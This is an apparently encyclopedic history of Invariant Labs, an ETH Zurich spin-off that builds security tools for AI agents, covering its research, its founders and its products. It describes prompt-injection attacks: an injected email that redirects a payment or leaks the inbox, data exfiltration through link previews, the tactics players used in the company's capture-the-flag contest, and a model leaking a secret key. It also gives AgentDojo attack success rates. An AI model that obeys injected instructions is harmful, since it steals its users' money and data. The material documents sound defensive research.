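# Invariant Labs: its origins at ETH Zurich and its history as a company

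## The ETH Zurich laboratory and the research behind the company

Invariant Labs was a Zurich company that built tools to make AI agents secure and reliable. It grew out of research at ETH Zurich, a Swiss federal university of technology, and became a separate company in 2024. In June 2025 Snyk, which sells security software to programmers, bought it for an undisclosed price, according to SiliconANGLE's *Snyk acquires Invariant Labs to expand AI agent security capabilities* (2025).

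An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out through software tools. *Security, Privacy, and Safety for Agentic AI Systems*, from the UW Security and Privacy Research Lab, defines agents roughly as systems that take instructions in ordinary language and act on the user's behalf. For example, an agent asked to pay an electricity bill that came by email calls one tool to read the inbox and another to make the transfer.

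Now suppose the email contains an instruction to send the money to a different account, and the agent obeys. This is an example of prompt injection, in which text that an agent reads makes it follow an outsider's instructions instead of its user's. The attack can work because the model receives the user's request and the email as one stream of text, in which nothing reliably separates instructions from information.

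A trace is the recorded sequence of messages, tool calls and tool results. Here it would contain the user's request, the call to the inbox, the text of the email and the call that moved the money. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in November 2024, is an open standard for connecting AI applications, including agents, to outside tools and data such as inboxes and banks. The maker of a calendar program, for example, can write one MCP server, and any AI application that supports the standard can then use the calendar. MCP came out after the company was founded and after nearly all the research described below.

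### From program analysis to language models

Announcing the company's status as an ETH spin-off, Fischer (2024) wrote in *ETH Spin-Off* that it built on its founding team's earlier research at the university. Most of that research came from the Secure, Reliable, and Intelligent Systems (SRI) Lab, Martin Vechev's group in the computer science department. The lab now works mainly on controlling large language models, evaluating them reliably, and protecting them and the data they handle. It also has projects on watermarking, AI regulation, and quantum computing.

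Vechev came to ETH from IBM's T.J. Watson Research Center, where he worked from 2007 to 2011, according to *Prof. Martin Vechev* from INSAIT, the research institute he founded in Sofia. His original field was programming languages. In a profile for a 2017 conference, he still called his group the Software Reliability Lab and listed his interests as program analysis, program synthesis, machine learning for programming languages and concurrency. Program analysis uses software to find bugs in other software or to prove that it lacks certain kinds of bug. The SRI Lab's news archive begins with work of this sort, followed by JSNice, which learned from existing code to guess sensible names in JavaScript programs, and later by several tools for checking smart contracts, the programs that run on blockchains.

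Around 2018 the group began applying the same methods to neural networks. In *AI2*, Gehr, Mirman and colleagues (2018) set out to certify local robustness, meaning that a network gives the same label to every input close to a given one. For example, a network that recognizes a photograph of a stop sign should still recognize it when each pixel is changed slightly. Testing cannot prove this, because there are too many altered versions to try. Abstract interpretation, a technique from program analysis, passes a shape containing all of them through the network and computes a region guaranteed to contain every possible output. If the whole region has one label, the network is robust around that input. Otherwise the result is inconclusive, because the computed region may be larger than the actual set of outputs.

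Marc Fischer and Mislav Balunović, two of the people behind Invariant Labs, trained at the lab. They are the first two names on *DL2*, a 2019 paper on training and querying neural networks with logical constraints. The SRI Lab's *Safe Artificial Intelligence* lists the paper among its certification work. Balunović, whose doctoral adviser was Vechev according to INSAIT's *Dr. Mislav Balunović*, also worked on certifying networks against geometric changes to an image, such as rotation. Fischer worked on randomized smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of an input and derives a statistical guarantee from the vote. The method remained an interest of his, and the bibliography *Marc Fischer* includes a 2025 doctoral thesis on extending it to new applications.

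Luca Beurer-Kellner came from a different research background. The earliest papers Beurer-Kellner lists, from 2022, are about bug detectors that learn from data and the automatic configuration of computer networks. The next paper, written with Fischer and Vechev, presents a programming language for language models.

### LMQL: a prompt as a program

A programmer who wanted to use a language model inside a larger program in 2022 had an awkward job. The model returned free text, which might run on too long or arrive in the wrong format, and the programmer had to cut it up, check it and often ask again. Beurer-Kellner, Fischer and Vechev (2022), in *Prompting Is Programming*, proposed writing the prompt and the checks together as one program. They called the language LMQL, for Language Model Query Language, and presented it at the programming-languages conference PLDI in 2023. A small query,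 adapted from one of theirs, looks like this:

```
argmax
    "Things to pack for a trip:\n"
    for i in range(2):
        "- [THING]\n"
    "Pack this one first: [ITEM]."
from "EleutherAI/gpt-j-6B"
where
    THING in ["passport", "charger", "keys"]
```

The quoted lines are prompt text. A name in square brackets is a placeholder that the model fills, and the loop is ordinary Python, so the model fills THING twice. The first line selects the decoding method (`argmax` takes the most likely token each time), and `from` names the model. The `where` clause restricts each THING to an entry from the list. ITEM has no constraint, so the model may put anything there, including something that is not on the list.

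The enforcement happens while the model writes. A language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one, and at each step it assigns every token i in its vocabulary a probability pᵢ. LMQL computes a mask m, with mᵢ = 0 for tokens that would certainly break the constraint and mᵢ = 1 for the rest. It then draws the next token from the rescaled probabilities

p′ᵢ = mᵢpᵢ / Σⱼ mⱼpⱼ.

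In one example from the paper, the only allowed value is "Stephen Hawking" and the model has so far produced "Steph". The mask then allows only tokens that begin the remainder, "en Hawking". Beurer-Kellner and colleagues proved that their masks never remove a token that could still lead to a legal answer. Some bad tokens can slip through, and LMQL then has to backtrack. The certification work likewise computes sets that may be too large but never too small.

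Beurer-Kellner and colleagues reported that LMQL cut costs by 26 to 85 percent. On two benchmarks of reasoning questions, it reduced the number of billable tokens by 27 and 31 percent, while accuracy stayed level or rose by about one percentage point. The 85 percent figure comes from a single arithmetic problem, where the count fell from 3,649 tokens to 550, though the model, GPT-J, got the answer wrong. Much of the saving depended on the choice of baseline, a program that fetched text in chunks and resent the growing prompt, which was billed again with each call. LMQL could finish in one call. The researchers used GPT-J and OPT-30B, open models of the time, and estimated costs at GPT-3's price. Both the models and the pricing have changed since, so the figures are best read as a 2022 result.

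The paper used the term "interaction trace" for the full transcript of a query, with the model's answers filled in. These traces contained only text at the time, but the term remained in use after the paper.

### Better constraints, and a list of failures

Constraining a model can make its output worse, an effect the LMQL experiments did not show. Beurer-Kellner, Fischer and Vechev (2024), in *Guiding LLMs The Right Way*, traced this to a mismatch between tokens and grammar. When writing JSON, a common data format, a model might normally use a single token that contains both a space and an opening quotation mark. A naive checker that works through the grammar one symbol at a time forbids that token. The model must then produce the same text with a sequence of tokens that was rare in its training data, and what it writes afterwards gets worse.

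They measured the loss of accuracy using Mistral 7B on grade-school math problems with answers in JSON. Accuracy was 41.5 percent without constraints, 30.8 percent with naive constraints, and 41.8 percent with their own algorithm, DOMINO. DOMINO works out in advance which grammar symbols each token could span, so during generation a parser only has to discard the options that are illegal at that point. It is meant to let the constrained model produce every valid output that the unconstrained model could have produced. In their comparison of existing tools, they marked their own software, LMQL, as failing this standard.

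DOMINO guarantees that an answer is syntactically valid, but not that it is true or safe. A separate effort, the LVE Project (short for language model vulnerabilities and exposures), collected failures of truth and safety in a public repository with five categories: privacy, reliability, responsibility, security and trust. Prompt injection came under security. Each entry specified the exact prompt, settings and model version, and included an automatic check, so that other people could reproduce the failure.

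The documentation's worked example dates from October 2023. The system prompt gave GPT-3.5 a secret key, "Elephant123", and forbade the model to reveal it. The user then asked for the key in Caesar cipher, with the original alongside. The model printed the original but got the cipher wrong, turning the eight-letter word into seven letters. The entry's author is "mbalunovic", Balunović's online handle. The LVE Project also offered ETH students access keys for OpenAI's models. The project does not seem to have lasted long, since a copy of its GitHub data in Good First Issue's *lve-org/lve* dates the last code change to 12 March 2024.

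### Why controlling text does not control actions

*Prompting Is Programming* already contained a simple agent. One of its case studies implements ReAct, in which a model alternates between written thoughts and actions such as looking something up on Wikipedia. The `where` clause requires each action to be either Search or Finish, but the subject of a search only has to end at a quotation mark. The programmer can therefore be sure that a search will be well-formed, but not what the model will search for.

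This hardly matters for a Wikipedia search, but a bank transfer call with perfect syntax can pay the wrong person. A programmer could tighten the constraint to allow only payees from a fixed list, which is a defense where such a list exists. Often none does, because the same action can be fine in one situation and harmful in another. For example, emailing an outside address is ordinary office work, but doing so on instructions from a web page, just after opening a confidential file, is a data leak. The two emails may be identical in form and distinguishable only by the steps that came before them.

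The ReAct loop has a second weakness, though there was no particular reason to worry about it in 2022. It inserts whatever Wikipedia returns directly into the prompt. This allows prompt injection, and masking the model's output does not keep injected text out of the prompt.

On this view, an agent needs a rule about the whole trace. Invariant Labs later called such a rule a policy. It states which sequences of actions are forbidden, and ordinary software checks it. Balunović, Beurer-Kellner and Fischer proposed rules of this kind in a 2024 workshop paper on formal guarantees for agents. Balunović still lists formal methods for agent safety as a research interest, after working at an agent-security startup and moving toward AI for mathematics.

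Another ETH group besides the SRI Lab was involved. Florian Tramèr, a professor in the same department, runs the SPY Lab (Secure and Private AI), which designs attacks to find out how badly a system can behave in the worst case. Tramèr, but not Vechev, co-authored AgentDojo, a test environment for prompt injection, with Balunović, Beurer-Kellner and Fischer. Invariant Labs' *Invariant Research wins first prize of Center for AI Safety competition* (2025) describes AgentDojo as joint work of the company and the university.

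### Six spin-offs

Members of the SRI Lab were regularly starting companies well before Invariant. The lab counts six spin-offs that its members co-founded, three of which have been acquired.

| Company | What it does | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| DeepCode | Finds bugs and security flaws in code | Snyk bought it in 2020 |
| ChainSecurity | Audits smart contracts | PwC bought it in 2020 |
| LatticeFlow | Helps organizations build trustworthy AI | No sale |
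| Invariant Labs | Secures AI agents | Snyk bought it in 2025 |
| NetFabric | Applies AI to computer networks | No sale |
| LogicStar | Builds AI that maintains software | No sale |

Petar Tsankov, who worked with Vechev as a doctoral student, co-founded ChainSecurity and now runs LatticeFlow, according to Green Transition's *Dr. Petar Tsankov*. Benjamin Bichsel, another former doctoral student, is chief executive of NetFabric, which was founded in 2024 according to the company database Zonebourse.

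DeepCode matters most to Invariant's later history. Vechev and his doctoral student Veselin Raychev built a prototype in 2013, as Global University Venturing reported, and Vechev co-founded the company in 2016. The research received public funding. In the European Research Council (ERC) interview *Building the next generation AI systems*, Vechev said his ERC project had helped create a start-up. DeepCode's software learned what mistakes look like from large amounts of existing code, and it scanned new code fast enough to warn programmers as they typed.

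DeepCode had good technology but no quick way to sell it. It had raised CHF 3.92 million but would have needed several more years to bring its product to market, according to Startupticker.ch's *London and Swiss-based deeptech startups merge to support over 1.5 million developers*. Snyk, which already had customers, announced the purchase on 23 September 2020 in *Accelerating our developer-first vision with DeepCode* (2020). The deal closed on 5 November, according to VISCHER (2021), the law firm that advised Snyk in Switzerland.

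Snyk's purchase of DeepCode seems to have been a commercial success. INSAIT, Vechev's own institute, puts the revenue of the resulting product, Snyk Code, at more than $100 million a year. It gave the figure while promoting LogicStar, which DeepCode's former chief executive Boris Paskalev started with Raychev and others, but Snyk uses the same number. By 2025, Snyk had owned one company from Vechev's laboratory for almost five years and had built a major product on it. This does not prove that the first deal led to the purchase of Invariant Labs, but Snyk linked the two teams when it announced that purchase, describing the new one as spun out of ETH Zurich "just like the Deepcode AI team".

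## Founders, founding dates, funding and team

Invariant Labs became a legal entity on 22 March 2024 and announced on 12 August that it had become an official ETH Zurich spin-off. SiliconANGLE, reporting the company's sale to Snyk, correctly gave 2024 as the year of the spin-off.

### Registration and spin-off status

The March date comes from the commercial register, the official Swiss record of companies, their directors and their share capital. Moneyhouse's *Invariant Labs AG*, a company profile that draws on register data, gives the date and the company's stated purpose, which is to provide IT services, and in particular to develop software and sell related products. That purpose would suit almost any software firm and doesn't mention AI or security. AG stands for Aktiengesellschaft, the Swiss form of company limited by shares.

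An AG does not exist until it is registered. Before registration, its founders have to write articles of incorporation, pay at least CHF 50,000 into a blocked bank account and have a notary certify the formation, according to the Canton of Zurich's *Forming a public limited company (AG)*. Invariant Labs' founders must therefore have been preparing the company for some time before 22 March.

The university awards the label "ETH Spin-off" to companies. DUZ (2023), a German higher education magazine, reported that ETH protects both the name and its logo. A team in the university's entrepreneurship group helps assess which companies qualify, according to the ETH Board's *How the ETH start-up ecosystem works*.

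ETH Zurich's central requirement for a spin-off today is that the company's business rests on ETH research findings. The university gave this definition in *ETH Zurich sees record number of new companies* (2026), where it also explained "ETH Start-up", a label introduced in 2025 for companies whose founders use knowledge they gained at ETH but do not rely on its research. Some of these companies would previously have counted as spin-offs, so spin-off status in 2024 did not prove that a company relied on ETH research. The founders' published papers are better evidence of Invariant Labs' connection to that research.

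ETH's guidelines also cover the roles that professors may take in a spin-off, the size of their stakes and the handling of conflicts of interest. The university was already revising them in 2023. Bär & Karrer (2025), the law firm that advised ETH, announced the revised rules and the university's first dedicated policy on equity and licensing in September 2025. Today's terms may therefore differ from those that applied to Invariant Labs.

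In the years after their founding, recognized spin-offs get advice, licenses for ETH technology and chances to meet investors. During the start-up phase, DUZ reported, ETH also provides offices, laboratories and IT services, and lets them use specialized equipment on good terms. ETH earns money from the licenses and from any stake it holds in a spin-off that is bought by another company or goes public. Whether ETH held a stake in Invariant Labs does not seem to be public.

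The status was useful but not rare, since ETH recognized 37 spin-offs in 2024. Fischer announced it on 12 August but did not say when ETH had made its decision, so ETH may have recognized the company earlier. In its press release on the purchase, Snyk (2025) also called the company an affiliated startup of the ETH AI Center, a separate tie to the university.

### Who founded the company

One account names Vechev, Tramèr and "three of their graduates" as co-founders. It survives in Parsers VC's *Invariant Labs*, a database entry that lists it as a press item of 26 June 2025 without naming the publisher. It has the same headline as Snyk's press release from two days earlier and describes the company's software in almost the same words. But the sentence about the founders is not in Snyk's release, so someone at the unnamed outlet must have added it. That person may have known the company well,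 or may have seen two professors on its website and assumed that they were founders. There is no way to tell without the original article, which has not been found.

The other records use different titles for the same five people.

| Record | Fischer | Beurer-Kellner | Balunović | Vechev | Tramèr |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Register notices of 2025 | Director and managing director until August | Director and managing director until August | Director and managing director until February | Not named | Not named |
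| Company website | Chief executive | Chief technology officer | Not listed | Adviser | Adviser |
| Snyk's press release | Co-founder, chief executive and one of four leaders | One of four leaders | Not named | One of four leaders | One of four leaders |
| Press item on Parsers VC | Not named | Not named | Not named | Co-founder | Co-founder |

The register is the strongest of these records, but it shows only who had the legal power to act for the company. Fischer, Beurer-Kellner and Balunović each had sole signature, so any one of them could bind the company without the others. Three managing directors from Vechev's laboratory fit the phrase "three of their graduates" well. However, the 2025 notices record their departures, which proves that the three held these posts by then, but not that they had held them since March 2024. The register does not list an AG's shareholders, and Moneyhouse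 has no information about who owned the company. The best evidence of who legally founded it would be the notarized deed of formation.

Invariant Labs' team page, *About*, lists no one as a founder. It gives Hemang Sarkar's title as "Founding Software Engineer", which start-ups commonly use for an early employee. Fischer's spin-off announcement refers to "the founding team" without naming its members. The SRI Lab's list of spin-offs credits "members" as co-founders, which could mean Vechev, the former doctoral students or all of them.

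A professor can be both a co-founder and an adviser, by helping to start a company, owning part of it and then only giving advice. According to the Swiss Federal Audit Office's *Cross-sectional audit of secondary occupations with a focus on conflicts of interest* (2023), professors at the federal institutes of technology may take part in new spin-offs. Some of the institutions cap professors' shareholdings, partly because a stake makes a professor less independent, and partly because a professor's influence can hold a start-up back if it lasts too long. Outside work was also fairly common at ETH Zurich, where the office counted 82 professors out of about 570 with at least one secondary occupation in June 2022.

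Snyk's statement that the professors helped lead the company is harder to reconcile with the website. It comes from the short company description at the end of a press release, and Snyk, as the buyer, had an obvious reason to feature two well-known professors prominently. The website is probably the better guide to their day-to-day role, since Invariant Labs itself chose the word "adviser".

On this evidence, Fischer was certainly a co-founder, and Beurer-Kellner and Balunović very probably were. Vechev and Tramèr may well have been too, but the only account that names them as co-founders has no known author.

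### Balunović's departure

On 25 February 2025 the Swiss Official Gazette of Commerce, which publishes changes to the register, reported that Balunović was no longer a director or managing director of Invariant Labs. He had left the role before that date. The notice cites a previous one from 9 December 2024, but its subject is unclear because Moneyhouse reproduces only the three most recent notices, which do not include it.

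Balunović may have stopped working at the company well before February. An undated version of the team page, apparently from September 2024, does not include Balunović. If that date is right, Balunović remained registered as a managing director for about five months after disappearing from the website. The company may have been slow to report a departure to the register, or Balunović may still have worked there without appearing on the page.

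An October 2024 copy of Invariant Labs' *Careers* page describes a team with Olympiad gold medalists and experience at Facebook and Twitter. This fits Balunović, who won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad and interned at both companies, but it does not show that Balunović was still at Invariant Labs in October, because it may also describe other people. According to a later version of the team page, the team had gold medals in informatics as well as mathematics, and Balunović's informatics medals were silver.

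On 7 February 2025, less than three weeks before the notice appeared, Balunović and colleagues released MathArena, a website that tests language models on recent mathematics competitions, whose problems are unlikely to have been in the models' training data. Further work on mathematical reasoning followed that year, including *Proof or Bluff?*, which evaluated models on the 2025 USA Math Olympiad. Vechev was a co-author of that paper, so Balunović was still collaborating with the laboratory.

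Balunović does not name Invariant Labs or give a reason for leaving on his own website. His new work overlapped with the end of his directorship, but it is unclear from the dates which led to the other.

### Share capital and funding

Invariant Labs had a share capital of CHF 100,000, the legal minimum for an AG. Founders need to pay in only half of this at the start. Share capital is the total face value of a company's shares, so it shows very little about how much money the company raised. If an investor pays CHF 1 million for new shares with a face value of CHF 10,000, the share capital rises by CHF 10,000 and the other CHF 990,000 goes into the company's reserves.

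Issuing new shares to an investor normally raises the share capital at least a little, but Invariant Labs' capital was still at the minimum in Moneyhouse's profile after the sale to Snyk. This is weak evidence against an ordinary investment round. It does not rule out a convertible loan, which leaves the share capital unchanged until the lender exchanges the loan for shares. Grants and payments from customers do not affect the share capital either.

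Tech.eu's *Invariant Labs*, an entry in a database of European technology companies, lists no funding rounds, no investors and a total of €0 raised. The entry also has no founding year, and its description of the company matches a sentence in Snyk's press release. Tech.eu seems to have added the company because of the sale, without any earlier information about it, so the entry doesn't show that Invariant Labs raised no money.

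The company almost certainly had some money beyond its share capital. Its website listed six staff, and even if some worked part-time, their salaries in Zurich would probably have used up CHF 100,000 within months. ETH offered help that could have reduced the company's need for investors. The university's Pioneer Fellowship gives researchers CHF 150,000, 18 months of coaching, and access to laboratories, computers and offices to turn a master's or doctoral project into a product. ETH awards 12 to 15 fellowships a year, funded by donors to the ETH Foundation. Founders could also stay employed at the university while gradually reducing their hours. The spin-off founders whom the Swiss Federal Audit Office consulted valued the economic security this gave them.

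There is no known record of anyone at Invariant Labs using either option. The SafeBench prize that AgentDojo won in 2025 was a research award, not company funding. No funding round, outside investor or grant to the company is publicly known, though a private company can raise money without announcing it.

### The team

The earlier team page lists six staff and two advisers. Besides Fischer and Beurer-Kellner, the staff were two software engineers, Hemang Sarkar and Kristian Bonde Nielsen; a research engineer, Marco Milanta; and Aleksei Kudrinskii, a software engineer and master's thesis student. The recruitment page of October 2024 describes a team with backgrounds at ETH, Stanford and Cambridge, and at companies including Google Brain, Adobe and Snyk. At least one member therefore seems to have had a connection to Snyk eight months before Snyk announced the purchase, though the page does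 not name anyone.

A copy of Invariant Labs' team page from 21 September 2025 lists seven staff and the same two advisers. Lavinia Petrache had become head of product, the only new senior role, and Zishan Wei a software engineering intern. Kudrinskii was no longer listed. Neither version of the page lists anyone in sales or marketing, which suggests that the company was still mostly engineers and researchers.

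The later list is a poor guide to the team in September 2025. Snyk had announced the purchase three months earlier, and a register notice of 19 August had reported that Fischer and Beurer-Kellner were no longer directors or managing directors, as Snyk's appointees took over the board. The website still called them chief executive and chief technology officer. They may have kept those titles within Snyk, or nobody may have updated the page since before the sale. If the page does predate the sale, a reasonable estimate is that Snyk acquired a team of about seven people, including one intern.

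## From formal guarantees to security products

In October 2024 Invariant Labs described its mission as making AI agents "secure, trustworthy and reliable" so that people could use their full power. An agent is secure if an outsider cannot turn it against its user, and reliable if it does its job without failing. It can have either quality without the other. For example, an agent that ignores every injected instruction may still book the wrong flight. The company worked on both security and reliability from the start, but by 2025 most of its effort seems to have gone into security.

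### Why web agents failed

Invariant Labs' first blog post, *What we've learned from analyzing hundreds of AI web agent traces* (10 July 2024), was about reliability. In it, Balunović studied an agent built on SteP, then the leading method on WebArena, a benchmark of tasks on five websites. The post covers two of the sites, a map service and the administration pages of an online shop.

Some of the failures had little to do with the language model. One agent, looking for a bar near a concert hall, typed the same search about 20 times. Its typing tool added text to the search box without clearing it first, so each attempt garbled the query further. Another agent kept clicking a dropdown menu because it had no working way to choose an option. Balunović fixed both problems by changing the tools.

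Other failures came from the model. It invented a customer's name and email address to fill in a contact form, and when a user asked for the best-selling products of January 2023, it listed the current best sellers. Balunović added instructions to the prompt to discourage such mistakes, but did not think this would completely stop the model from inventing information.

The agent's success rate rose from 30 to 46 percent on the map tasks and from 24 to 31 percent on the shop tasks. The fixes removed real bugs, but Balunović also switched to a newer model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and did not report the two effects separately, so the fixes' share of the gain is unknown.

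### Checking actions instead of text

Later that month the company presented its approach to security at a workshop of ICML, a machine learning conference. Balunović, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues (2024) argued in *AI Agents with Formal Security Guarantees* that software cannot reliably recognize malicious text. They tested an existing prompt injection detector on five customer comments. It flagged a harmless review and missed the one comment that contained an injection. The test shows that the detector can make both kinds of error, but five hand-picked comments cannot establish how often it does.

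Their alternative was the Analyzer, an open-source program that checks what the agent is about to do. Before each tool call, it compares the trace t = (t₁, …, tₙ) with a policy. Each rule in the policy consists of variables V and conditions C. A rule applies if there is some way f of matching its variables to elements of the trace that makes every condition true:

c(f(v₁), …, f(vₖ)) = 1 for every c in C.

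If a rule applies, the Analyzer raises an error. If none does, the action goes ahead.

The documentation, Invariant Labs' *Invariant Agent Stack*, has an example in which a user asks an agent to reply to a message from Peter. A slightly shortened version of its rule looks like this:

```
raise "no mail to strangers after reading the inbox" if:
    (first: ToolCall) -> (second: ToolCall)
    first is tool:get_inbox
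    second is tool:send_email({ to: "^(?!Peter$).*$" })
```

The arrow means that the first call comes before the second. The pattern in the last line matches every recipient except Peter.

The trace begins with the user's request (t₁). The agent then calls the inbox tool (t₂) and receives two messages (t₃), Peter's question and a stranger's email containing an injected instruction. The agent follows the instruction and prepares to send the contents of the inbox to the stranger's address (t₄). The Analyzer finds a match, with t₂ as the first call and t₄ as the second, and raises an error before the email goes out. The program around the agent can return this error to the agent or ask a person to confirm the action, according to Invariant Labs' *Agents with Formal Security Guarantees* (2024).

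The Analyzer does not need to classify the stranger's email as malicious or benign, so an attacker cannot evade it by rewording the email, as they might with a detector.

### The limits of the guarantee

The formal guarantee is that an action the Analyzer allows breaks none of the policy's rules. The rule above covers only email, so it would not stop the agent from sending the stranger the same information in a calendar invitation. It would also allow a reply to Peter containing whatever the attacker wanted him to read.

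Some harm happens outside the trace. Balunović and colleagues described an agent that summarizes customer feedback and sends the summary to its own user on Slack, a workplace chat service. Slack automatically fetches a preview of any link in a message, and that request can carry private data to an outsider's server even though the agent messaged only its user. The researchers demonstrated the problem in two widely used agent products, whose makers then fixed it. A policy can forbid messages with link previews after the agent has read a document, but only if the person writing the policy knows that previews can leak data.

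A rule may also fail to express what its author meant, and the Analyzer would still enforce it as written. One example in the paper is meant to stop an agent from running a risky kind of code after it visits an untrusted website. As printed, its pattern matches addresses that begin with "trusted.com", so the rule would apply only after visits to the trusted site. The company's blog post contains the same rule.

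Other conditions depend on detectors, for example to recognize personal information. The Analyzer still applies the rule exactly, but the detector's result may be wrong.

Conversely, a policy can block harmless work. Suppose Peter asks to move a meeting, and the user tells the agent to read the message and let Anna know. After the agent reads the inbox, the rule blocks its email to Anna because she is not Peter, just as it blocked the one to the stranger. The rule would even block a birthday greeting to Anna that used nothing from the inbox, because the paper defines information flow purely by the order of events. Like the sets in the founders' earlier certification research, this definition may include too much but is meant to leave nothing out, because within a single trace, information can reach an email only if the agent read it first.

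A developer can loosen the rule, for instance to allow any address at the user's own company. The paper's evaluation consists of case studies, so it is unclear how much harmless work a typical policy would still block. Others, including researchers at Microsoft, took up the same general idea. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf et al., 2025) models both how secure an agent's planner is and what it can still do.

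### The hacking contest

From 5 August to 2 September 2024, the company ran a contest in which the public could attack an agent, with a prize of $250 each week. Invariant Labs' *Invariant Summer '24 CTF Challenge* (2024) gives the rules. (CTF stands for "capture the flag", a contest in which players try to obtain hidden data.) The agent summarized customer feedback and posted the summary to a private channel on the chat service Discord. One fictional customer had included a password by mistake, and players had to extract it by submitting their own feedback.

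Invariant Labs' *Cracking the Code* (2024) reported almost 19,000 submissions across three levels.

| Level | Conditions | Submissions |
|---|---|---|
| Playground | Players could read the summary | 15,894 |
| Easy | The summary went to a private channel | 2,230 |
| Hard | The agent read all players' feedback together | 808 |

Many players solved the easy level with link previews, which Discord also fetches automatically. This was the weakness from the July paper, and a rule like the one proposed there would probably have blocked it. On the hard level, players also had to make the agent follow their instructions rather than their rivals'. Some planted fake passwords. One winner submitted feedback seconds before and after each run, hoping that the first and last comments would influence the model most. Another found it easier to add to the agent's normal task than to replace it.

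The contest showed that strangers could get private data out of a simple agent. It is hard to tell how easily they could do so, because the company published the number of attempts but no success rate. The company released the anonymized prompts for other researchers to study.

### AgentDojo

Measuring a success rate requires tasks and attacks that researchers can repeat under the same conditions. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) provides both in a set of test environments with simulated applications and 74 tools in total. It pairs every user task in each environment with every attack goal there, which produces 629 security tests.

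| Environment | User tasks | Attack goals | Security tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 40 | 6 | 240 |
| Slack | 21 | 5 | 105 |
| Travel | 20 | 7 | 140 |
| Banking | 16 | 9 | 144 |
| Total | 97 | 27 | 629 |

In one banking test, the user asks the agent to pay a bill, while the attacker wants it to send as much money as possible to another account. After the agent has run through the whole task, ordinary code checks whether the user and the attacker each got what they wanted. The researchers didn't use a language model as the judge because an injection might fool it too.

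Most of the detailed experiments were on GPT-4o, where the main attack, in its strongest form, succeeded in 47.7 percent of tests. The paper's introduction gives a much lower figure, under 25 percent for the best agents, which may come from an earlier round of experiments. More capable models tended to be easier to attack, perhaps because weak models often failed at the attacker's task as well as the user's. In the Slack environment, where attackers controlled much of what the agent read, attacks on GPT-4o succeeded 92 percent of the time. Attacks never achieved one travel goal, which required two unrelated malicious actions.

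The most effective of the four defenses they tested cut the attack success rate to 7.5 percent by making the agent choose its tools before it read any outside text. An agent that only has to summarize emails, for example, would then have no tool for sending them. This defense cannot help when the user's task needs the same tools as the attack, which was true of 17 percent of the tests.

Debenedetti and colleagues also described an attack that even stricter isolation would miss, in which a hotel's listing persuades the agent to recommend that hotel. The agent gives bad advice but does nothing forbidden, so Invariant Labs' policies would also miss this attack. The Analyzer was not among the four defenses, so the paper provides no evidence of how well it works.

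AgentDojo brought the company its most visible recognition in April 2025, when it won a $50,000 first prize in SafeBench, a competition for benchmarks that measure AI risks. The competition drew nearly one hundred submissions and awarded three first prizes and five second prizes, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #53*.

Governments also used AgentDojo. According to *AgentDojo*, a guide from Britain's AI Security Institute, the institute's American counterpart extended the benchmark for a joint exercise. The American institute found that repeating attacks raised their average success rate from 57 to 80 percent, according to a summary by Weights & Biases. Real attackers can often try more than once, so a test with a single attempt may make an agent look safer than it is.

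The 2024 scores are now mainly of historical interest, and the benchmark's standard attacks have become too easy to stop. In *Indirect Prompt Injections*, Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues (2025) used a second language model to remove suspicious instructions from tool results before the agent read them. On a version of AgentDojo with 949 tests, this reduced the success rate of attacks against GPT-4o from 58 percent to zero. They concluded that the field needed stronger benchmarks because the existing ones had weak attacks, flawed measures of success and programming bugs.

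An attack success rate of zero can also have causes other than resistance to attacks. In *Render Before Reading* (2026), no attack on Claude Haiku 4.5 succeeded under the default instructions, but the agent often put off payments when the request lacked details. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026) criticizes AgentDojo and similar benchmarks for simple pass-or-fail checks, and recommends examining the agent's whole sequence of actions.

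Debenedetti and colleagues expected fixed attacks to go out of date, and designed AgentDojo so that others could add new ones. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) adds them with a program that repeatedly rewrites an attack, using only whether each version worked as feedback. Many defenses were much weaker against these attacks than against the fixed ones. Some defenses that limit an agent's actions held up better, which supports the general idea behind Invariant Labs' policies.

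Strict limits can reduce the number of tasks an agent completes, however. Bhagwatkar and colleagues cite results for CaMeL, a later system that controls how data may move through an agent. CaMeL stopped every attack but completed only 54 percent of tasks when there was no attack, compared with 83 percent for GPT-4o without a defense. The CaMeL figure comes from its developers' own tests, so the comparison is approximate.

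### Tools for finding mistakes

The company returned to reliability in December 2024, when Invariant Labs' *Releasing Explorer & Testing* (2024) announced that two of its debugging tools were now open source. One of them, Explorer, displays traces so that a developer can see where an agent went wrong. Explorer was already online, and the company had used it to publish traces from the hacking contest. In November the company had also launched a public collection of traces from popular benchmarks, according to Invariant Labs' *AgentDojo* (2024).

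Testing lets developers write automatic checks of an agent's behavior. In the documentation's example, a user asks about the weather in Paris and the agent answers about London. The test fails and highlights the word "London" in the trace. The test uses GPT-4o to find the place names, so unlike a simple policy rule, it depends on a language model. This is hard to avoid in reliability work, because a developer can state exactly which addresses an agent may write to but has no such rule for whether an answer is good.

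In an early description, Invariant Labs called the Analyzer a security scanner and gave only security examples. The later documentation also presents it as a tool for finding ordinary bugs, and its first example is a coding agent that keeps scrolling through a file.

### Guardrails and MCP

By April 2025 Invariant Labs was describing itself as "focused on building safe and secure agentic systems". Its main product was now Guardrails, which applies rules to an agent while it runs. Its *Invariant Agent Security* shows that these rules use the same language as the Analyzer, including the arrow, and that many come ready-made. A companion program, Gateway, sits between the agent and the model or tools it uses. It records the trace and enforces the rules, so developers need to change little of their code.

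According to Snyk, Guardrails also detects personal information, secrets, copyright infringement, harmful content and prompt injection. The 2024 paper had criticized reliance on injection detectors, but the Analyzer had included one from early on, so their use in Guardrails was not a complete reversal. A detector can catch some attacks that no rule covers, but it cannot provide the formal guarantee that the company started with.

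*Browser agents are less safe than their underlying models* (2025) reports one of the company's early tests, which used BrowserArt, a set of 100 harmful tasks for agents that control a web browser. The unprotected agent completed 67 of them, and with two guardrail checks it completed none. Checks that blocked everything would also have scored zero, so the result means little without a count of the harmless tasks they stopped.

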